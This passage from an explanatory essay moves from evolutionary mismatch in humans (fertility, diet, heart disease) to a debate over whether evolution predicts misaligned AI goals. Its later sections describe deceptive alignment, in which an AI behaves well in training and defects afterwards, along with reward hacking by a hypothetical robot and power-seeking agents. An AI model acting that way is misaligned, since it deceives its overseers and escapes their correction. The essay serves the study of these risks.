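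- Others point to culture. Kearney, Levine and Pardue (2022), in *The Puzzle of Falling US Birth Rates since the Great Recession*, could not explain most of the American decline after 2007 by changes in the economy, policy or contraceptive use. They suggest that younger adults have different priorities.
- An evolutionary alternative is that small families are still adaptive. If parents put more into each child, their children may do so well that the parents end up with more descendants in the long run.

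The last idea is the only one on which low fertility would not reduce fitness, and researchers can test it. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson did so in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society* (2012) by tracing the descendants of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. Children from small families did better at school and earned more, and so did their own children. But people who had fewer children also had fewer grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

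Low fertility seems to reduce fitness, at least in Sweden. Sexual desire is the drive whose broken link to births is easiest to see, but which drive is mismatched depends on why fertility is low. If cost matters most, it might be a desire for status or security that used to go together with having more children. If culture matters most, it might be the habit of copying successful people, who now tend to have small families.

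Fitness is also relative. When everyone in a population has one child, nobody has lower fitness than the others, even though the population shrinks. If the wish for a large family is partly inherited, it should spread, because those who have it leave more descendants. A drive that fits the new environment better could therefore evolve, but only over many generations.

A loss of fitness doesn't mean that people are failing by their own standards, since many have exactly as many children as they want. But in the United Nations Population Fund's *The Real Fertility Crisis* (2025), a survey of more than 14,000 adults in 14 countries, 39% said that money had led or would lead them to have fewer children than they wished. That is a problem for their welfare, regardless of its effect on fitness.

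### Are mismatch explanations too easy?

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued in 1979 that biologists were too quick to invent an adaptive purpose for every trait. Mismatch explanations leave twice as much room for invention, because they need one account of how a drive helped in the past and another of how it does harm now. Almost any modern problem can be blamed on a drive if we simply assume that the drive was once useful.

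ProSocial World replies that "just-so story" just means an untested hypothesis, and that every theory starts with those. That is partly fair, but a hypothesis gains support only from tests it could have failed. The claim that modern people are fat because they burn much less energy was a plausible mismatch story for decades, but measurements have largely refuted it. The mayfly hypothesis made a risky prediction about upright plastic sheets, which proved correct.

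Ancestral environments are hard to study, and this problem is more persistent. Researchers often compare industrial populations with people who live by foraging or small-scale farming. *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* starts with whether a condition is more common or more severe in the new environment, and uses these societies as the best available stand-in for the old one. It notes that these societies are not ancestral. They have their own histories, and many trade, farm or see doctors. There was also no single ancestral environment, since early humans lived in forests, in deserts and on coasts.

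Clogged arteries might result from infection, from ageing, from a trait that is useful in other ways, or from a mismatch with modern diets and habits. Kaplan, Thompson and colleagues (2017), in *Coronary atherosclerosis in indigenous South American Tsimane*, scanned 705 adults aged 40 or over among the Tsimane, a population of Bolivian foragers and farmers. Of these, 85% had no calcium deposits in their heart arteries, and hardly any had severe ones. Infection alone looks like a poor explanation, because the Tsimane carry many infections. Ageing alone is not enough either, because older Tsimane had much healthier arteries than Americans of the same age.

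But atherosclerosis also occurred in ancient people. *Atherosclerosis across 4000 years of human history* (Thompson, Allam and colleagues, 2013) reports probable or definite signs of the disease in about a third of 137 scanned mummies, including some hunter-gatherers. Smoke from indoor fires may have contributed, and mummies are a small and unusual sample. Still, the evidence supports the claim that modern life makes the disease worse, but not that ancestral life prevented it.

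Critics also object that humans don't simply follow old rules. People cook, diet, make laws about food and teach their children what to eat. Genes have changed too, as when populations that kept dairy animals evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. It is therefore risky to assume that a modern mind is a Stone Age one. But culture can also create mismatches. Inventing a new snack takes months, while developing customs that limit how much of it people eat may take much longer.

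Many drives still work in changed environments. Thirst keeps people alive in cities as it did on the savannah, and pain still makes them let go of hot pans. There is little research on how often drives keep working, partly because the word "mismatch" excludes such cases by definition. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (2022) tries to correct this imbalance by examining why some animals thrive after a rapid change while others struggle. In its framework, an animal can approach, avoid or ignore something new, and can err either by falling for a trap or by passing up a good new resource. Estimating how reliably drives carry over would require a sample of drives chosen before anyone knew which had failed, rather than a collection of striking failures.

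The best test of a particular drive is to change the suspected cue and keep everything else the same. Aquatic insects also lay eggs on solar panels, which polarize light even more strongly than water. According to ProSocial World, Horváth and colleagues made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive in 2010 by adding white, non-polarizing borders. Diet researchers can similarly vary how fast people can eat a meal, or how many calories it holds per gram, while keeping its ingredients the same. Researchers can't test family size this way because they can't switch off the suspected causes, such as wages, schools and customs, one at a time.

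## The argument from human evolution to AI goals

Contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children, and some AI researchers see a warning in this. Natural selection favoured reproduction in human ancestors for millions of years, yet people care about many other things. In the same way, developers who train an AI to want one thing may get an AI that wants another. The argument runs as follows:

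1. Natural selection optimized human ancestors for fitness.
2. It produced people who pursue other things, such as tasty food, sex and friendship.
3. In new environments, pursuing those things no longer reliably raises fitness.
4. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the respects that matter.
5. Therefore an AI trained towards one goal will acquire others, which will separate from the intended goal in new environments.

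The argument concludes that training will go wrong, not just that it can. One example is enough to support the weaker claim, which even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), a critique of the argument, accepts. A forecast that training will usually go wrong requires a much closer likeness between training and natural selection.

### From an illustration to a forecast

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use evolution only as an illustration. They call a system an optimizer if it searches possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective. Training is an optimizer because it searches for good settings of a network's weights. If the resulting network also searches, for example by planning, they call training the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer. The two can have different objectives.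 For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek red things. Hubinger and colleagues call making the two objectives match the inner alignment problem.

In this scheme, evolution is a base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers. Plants follow simple rules that selection tuned, but people plan, so they can do things new to evolution, such as building computers or deciding not to have children. According to a footnote, the comparison would not survive close scrutiny, but it is an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof.

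Hubinger and colleagues have a separate argument for why training might produce networks that plan. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities, and the environment has N variants that each need a different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits. Training spreads what is left over the variants, so each one gets

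(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and producing a network that can do 20 bits of search takes 600 of them. With 10 variants, direct tuning gives each variant 100 bits, while the searching network gives each 40 + 20 = 60. With 100 variants, direct tuning gives each 10 bits, and the searching network gives each 4 + 20 = 24. This is a toy model, but it suggests that the varied training environments that help learned rules to transfer may also favour networks that pursue goals of their own.

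Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from human evolution to AI goals in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Robin Hanson paraphrases their core argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) as the claim that knowing what process produced a mind doesn't help much in predicting what it will want outside the conditions of that process. For example, it would have been very hard to predict from human evolution that people would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. By the same argument, developers can't predict what the AIs they train today will want when they are far more powerful. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

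In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares distinguished two claims. The modest one is that people regularly trade fitness off against other values. The more controversial one is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Human behaviour is direct evidence for the modest claim, but it supports a forecast about AI only if an AI's goals relate to its training roughly as human goals relate to fitness.

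### Whether selection had a target

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, argues that natural selection favours particular traits at particular times, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. Sotala therefore doubts that selection optimized for fitness. For example, dark moths replaced pale ones when soot blackened English cities, and the pale ones returned when the air cleared. Some bacteria benefit from producing a toxin and its antidote until all their rivals are immune, after which they do better producing neither. A developer who always rewards the same thing gives an AI a much steadier target than natural selection gave any animal.

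The commenter leogao replied that the moths' colour did not change at random. Selection favoured whichever colour helped them survive and reproduce, so the target stayed the same while the traits changed. Similarly, a tactic might help the Go program AlphaGo early in training and hurt it once its opponents learned to counter it, although the objective was always to win. Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded directly for winning, whereas selection gave people a mixture of desires, only some of which directly concern children.

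The reply about the moths seems right, since a fixed objective can favour different traits in different environments. But Sotala's answer raises the separate question of whether a learner adopts a steady and explicit target as its own goal. Agents trained in CoinRun did not. They earned reward only for getting the coin, but learned to run to the end of the level.

Sotala also argues that people still have the desires selection gave them, including the desire to have children and look after them. According to leogao, old desires can produce very new behaviour. Blinking is close to a fixed action, but curiosity and the fear of death leave people to work out what to do. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people with the same drives as their ancestors wiped out smallpox after learning to manufacture microscopic biological products and setting up international bodies. An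 AI with equally abstract drives could change its behaviour just as suddenly when its options changed.

Sotala accepted this but thought that ancient people would have understood the campaign against smallpox and supported it. If an AI's drives carried over to new situations in the same way, people would generally be happy with the result. But ancient and modern people would both approve of ending smallpox because they share the drives behind it, so the comparison is reassuring only if the AI starts with the right drives.

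In *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), Jacob Cannell judges the outcome a success in terms of fitness, because human intelligence led to an enormous increase in the number of people. Cannell adds that if intelligent species often lost interest in reproducing, we should find the ruins of earlier ones. The absence of ruins is weak evidence, though, if species capable of leaving them hardly ever evolve. Critics reply that people knowingly pass up many chances to have more descendants. Both observations are correct, but Cannell is measuring fitness in the new environment and the critics are measuring the transfer loss.

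It is also unclear what would count as fitness in a very different future. A comment on *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* gives the example of people whose genes are no longer made of DNA. They would fail if selection's target was copies of DNA, but succeed if it was copies of genes in any material, and the history of selection is consistent with either target. A developer's intentions can be vague too, but people can ask the developer what they meant.

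### Training a mind or selecting a learner

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) rejects the analogy between AI training and natural selection. (A "sharp left turn" is a predicted point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not.) Pope argues that selection shaped only the genes for reward circuits and learning rules, and that each brain then learned for itself. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection makes one small change to the mix of genes. When a person dies, what they learned is lost, except what culture passes on.

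Pope concludes that modern people are new agents, trained in the modern environment with an old reward, rather than agents that trained in one environment and then moved to another. A child learns to want ice cream because she eats some and her reward circuits respond, not because she inherited a goal from the savannah that happens to cover it. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, also by Pope, adds that evolution couldn't select against eating ice cream because the ancestral environment had none, whereas developers can penalize bad behaviour when they see it.

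If this is right, the taste for ice cream is an intrinsic reward that transferred badly, like the bonus that kept rewarding an agent for useless keys, rather than a case of goal misgeneralization. Human evolution would then be good evidence about rewards selected in one environment and reused in another, but poor evidence about what a network learns from a correct reward.

To repeat evolution's failure by the same mechanism, Pope says, a developer would have to do three things:

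- create an inner learner whose own reward makes no mention of human goals;
- give it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process;
- let it run with no supervision from the outer process.

Pope compares this to a car maker that fits landmines instead of hubcaps, from which other car makers have nothing to learn about explosions.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that if understanding a past case made it irrelevant, we would have to discard most comparisons with the past. This is a fair objection to Pope's general rule, but it doesn't show that training shares evolution's mechanism. Defenders of the argument from evolution need to show that it does, or find another mechanism with the same result. CoinRun provides an example of such a mechanism, at least in small agents.

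Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of Pope's description. In a 2007 essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky already described DNA as building brains with reward signals only distantly related to reproduction. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, the online supplement to their book, states that training adjusts every parameter of a network directly, while selection had to act through a genome of about 750 megabytes.

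They think this difference makes matters worse. Human ancestors benefited from looking friendly, and because selection had so few genes to work with, the simplest way to make them look friendly was to make them really friendly. Training can store huge numbers of conversational patterns in a model, so that shortcut is less necessary. They also argue that imitating human text doesn't make a model kind, since a model can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk.

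*The Evolution Argument Sucks* draws the opposite lesson from the small genome. No genome could make every adult, in every environment, want something as abstract as spreading genes. Selection's failure to do so is therefore weak evidence about what developers can do, since they adjust the network itself. Hubinger and colleagues add that a bottleneck like the genome favours compact solutions, including planning. The small genome may have made humans more likely both to have their own goals and to be kind. Training without such a bottleneck would weaken both pressures, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

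### Foresight, testing and retraining

Natural selection also had no foresight and did not intervene when an animal learned an unhelpful habit, whereas developers can inspect a system, retrain it and choose what it encounters in training. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training to breeding, in which someone who wants gentle dogs can expose each litter to strangers and breed from the calmest. *The Selfish Machine* compares training to domestication and warns about systems that go feral.

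But breeders select on behaviour, so an unintended goal survives selection if it produces the intended behaviour in every test. Hubinger and colleagues describe a worse possibility, which they call deceptive alignment. A system that understands its training well enough could behave as intended because that serves its own goal, and stop behaving that way once it doesn't. Dogs can't do this, so domestication is weak evidence about systems that can.

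Critics also say that analogies matter less now that there are trained AIs to study. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* illustrates this with war casualties. Most wars cause fewer than a million, but it would be absurd to estimate a particular war's casualties from that fact when there is direct evidence about that war. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, one speaker points out that developers train networks for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for.

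One commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* replied that the basic argument doesn't depend on evolution, because a good training score doesn't show what a network will do in unfamiliar conditions. Results like the theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the problem can arise, as the example of evolution had already suggested. Experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

### Drives as a reward function

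Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope about what evolution selected but is more worried about AI. In an answer to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes says evolution mostly produced an algorithm for learning within a lifetime, including its reward function. Psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby consider such learning less important, and Byrnes places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to them. Byrnes thinks hunger and sympathy are part of the reward function, and a person's goals are what the brain learns from it.

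The practical problem is then to design a good reward function. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) predicts that AI research will shift back from language models to reinforcement learning agents, as Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and David Silver also expect. Byrnes asks which rewards, if any, would produce agents that do not ruthlessly seek power. The companion post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), treats human social instincts as apparent proof that such rewards exist. Byrnes says the new field should cover ideas such as curiosity, reward shaping and inferring rewards from behaviour.

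A good reward is different from a good motivation. Byrnes argues in the comments that if developers could write the motivation they wanted as exact code, they could put it straight into the agent's planner and skip reinforcement learning. If they use it as a reward instead, the agent may still learn a different motivation.

Suppose a household robot earns reward whenever the people near it look happy. Among people who can send it away, it may learn to be helpful. If it later finds that a photograph of smiling faces also earns the reward, it no longer needs to help anyone to get it. Metoyer's agents had a similar shortcut, a button that emptied all their needs. A reward for sympathy would have to keep working when the agent gains options like these.

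Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that human kindness is easy to reproduce. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of their supplement, they guess that it grew out of early humans using their own brains as models of other people's. Most animals evolved no such kindness, and lions routinely kill other lions' cubs. Human instincts may therefore prove that a suitable reward exists, but not that anyone can find one for an AI. In the experiments by Booth and colleagues, the best reward for one learning algorithm was usually not the best for another, which is a further reason for caution.

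### Which kinds of training resemble evolution

Different comparisons can suit different AI systems. Like evolution, some kinds of training have an outer process that selects a reward or a learning rule and an inner learner that starts from scratch, while others have only one learner.

| Process | What someone or something selects | What learns from it | Closest biological comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
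| Natural selection | Genes for reward circuits and learning rules | A new brain in each lifetime | – |
| Search over rewards | The reward with the best results | A new agent in each run | Evolution of drives |
| DiscoRL | A learning rule | Many new agents | Evolution of learning |
| Training on a fixed reward | A reward that developers write | One policy | Learning in one lifetime |
| Language-model training | Text, then rewards for good answers | One network | Learning in one lifetime, with much closer supervision |

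Pope doubts that developers will ever use vastly more computing for the inner learner than for the outer process, because doing so is inefficient. The policy-transfer method MAML used 10 to 40 times as much computing in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and later researchers matched its results with almost no inner-loop computing. But searches over rewards do use far more computing for the inner learner. Metoyer's agents took 12 million steps to give a single candidate reward its initial score, and every agent started from scratch. The failure of the reward found by search when there was a reset button therefore closely parallels contraception.

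Ordinary training can also include an informal outer search when developers refine a reward by trial and error. They too select rewards by their results, but they can anticipate some problems.

It is harder to say whether the analogy with evolution applies to language models. A commenter on Pope's post asked whether long chains of reasoning restore the analogy, since a model may now think at length before its result is scored in training. Another replied that training can reward or penalize the reasoning itself, while selection could never act on an animal's thoughts. The same reply added that a model keeps its knowledge of human values from one chain to the next, while each brain has to start again. The first point does not hold when training scores only the final result. A system that kept learning for months between corrections would be even more like an animal learning over its lifetime.

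### What each view predicts

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that powerful AIs will want things that nobody could have foreseen from their training. Evidence against this would be researchers regularly and correctly predicting, from the rewards and data alone, what increasingly capable systems would pursue once they had new options. Because the prediction is about systems more powerful than today's, good behaviour by current systems is only weak evidence against it. But if good behaviour were not evidence at any level of ability, no observation could test the prediction until it was too late.

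Pope expects that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in capabilities, and expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs of technique and advance. Anyone can test this by picking a pair at random and checking whether the technique still works after the advance. Pope makes an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure, and sees more risk in AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, because they could drift away from human values.

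Pope's argument would be weaker if techniques often failed after ordinary improvements, or if agents that received the right reward in varied situations still competently pursued something else. CoinRun is a mild case of the second problem, because a few varied levels greatly reduced it. The cheese maze is a more serious case, because agents could see some counterexamples in training and still go to the corner.

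Sotala's argument implies that an agent's goals should match its training objective more closely when that objective stays constant than when it changes, as the pressures of evolution did. Brown and Young's retrained agents are consistent with this, since they kept some attraction to their first goal. If agents trained on one unchanging goal strayed from it just as far, that would count against the argument.

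In Byrnes's view, whether an agent is considerate or ruthless depends on its reward function. It would count against this view if highly capable reinforcement learning agents with plain task rewards stayed considerate even when ruthlessness would earn them more reward. It would also count against it if agents with rewards modelled on human social instincts behaved well in training but became ruthless as soon as they had new ways to earn reward.
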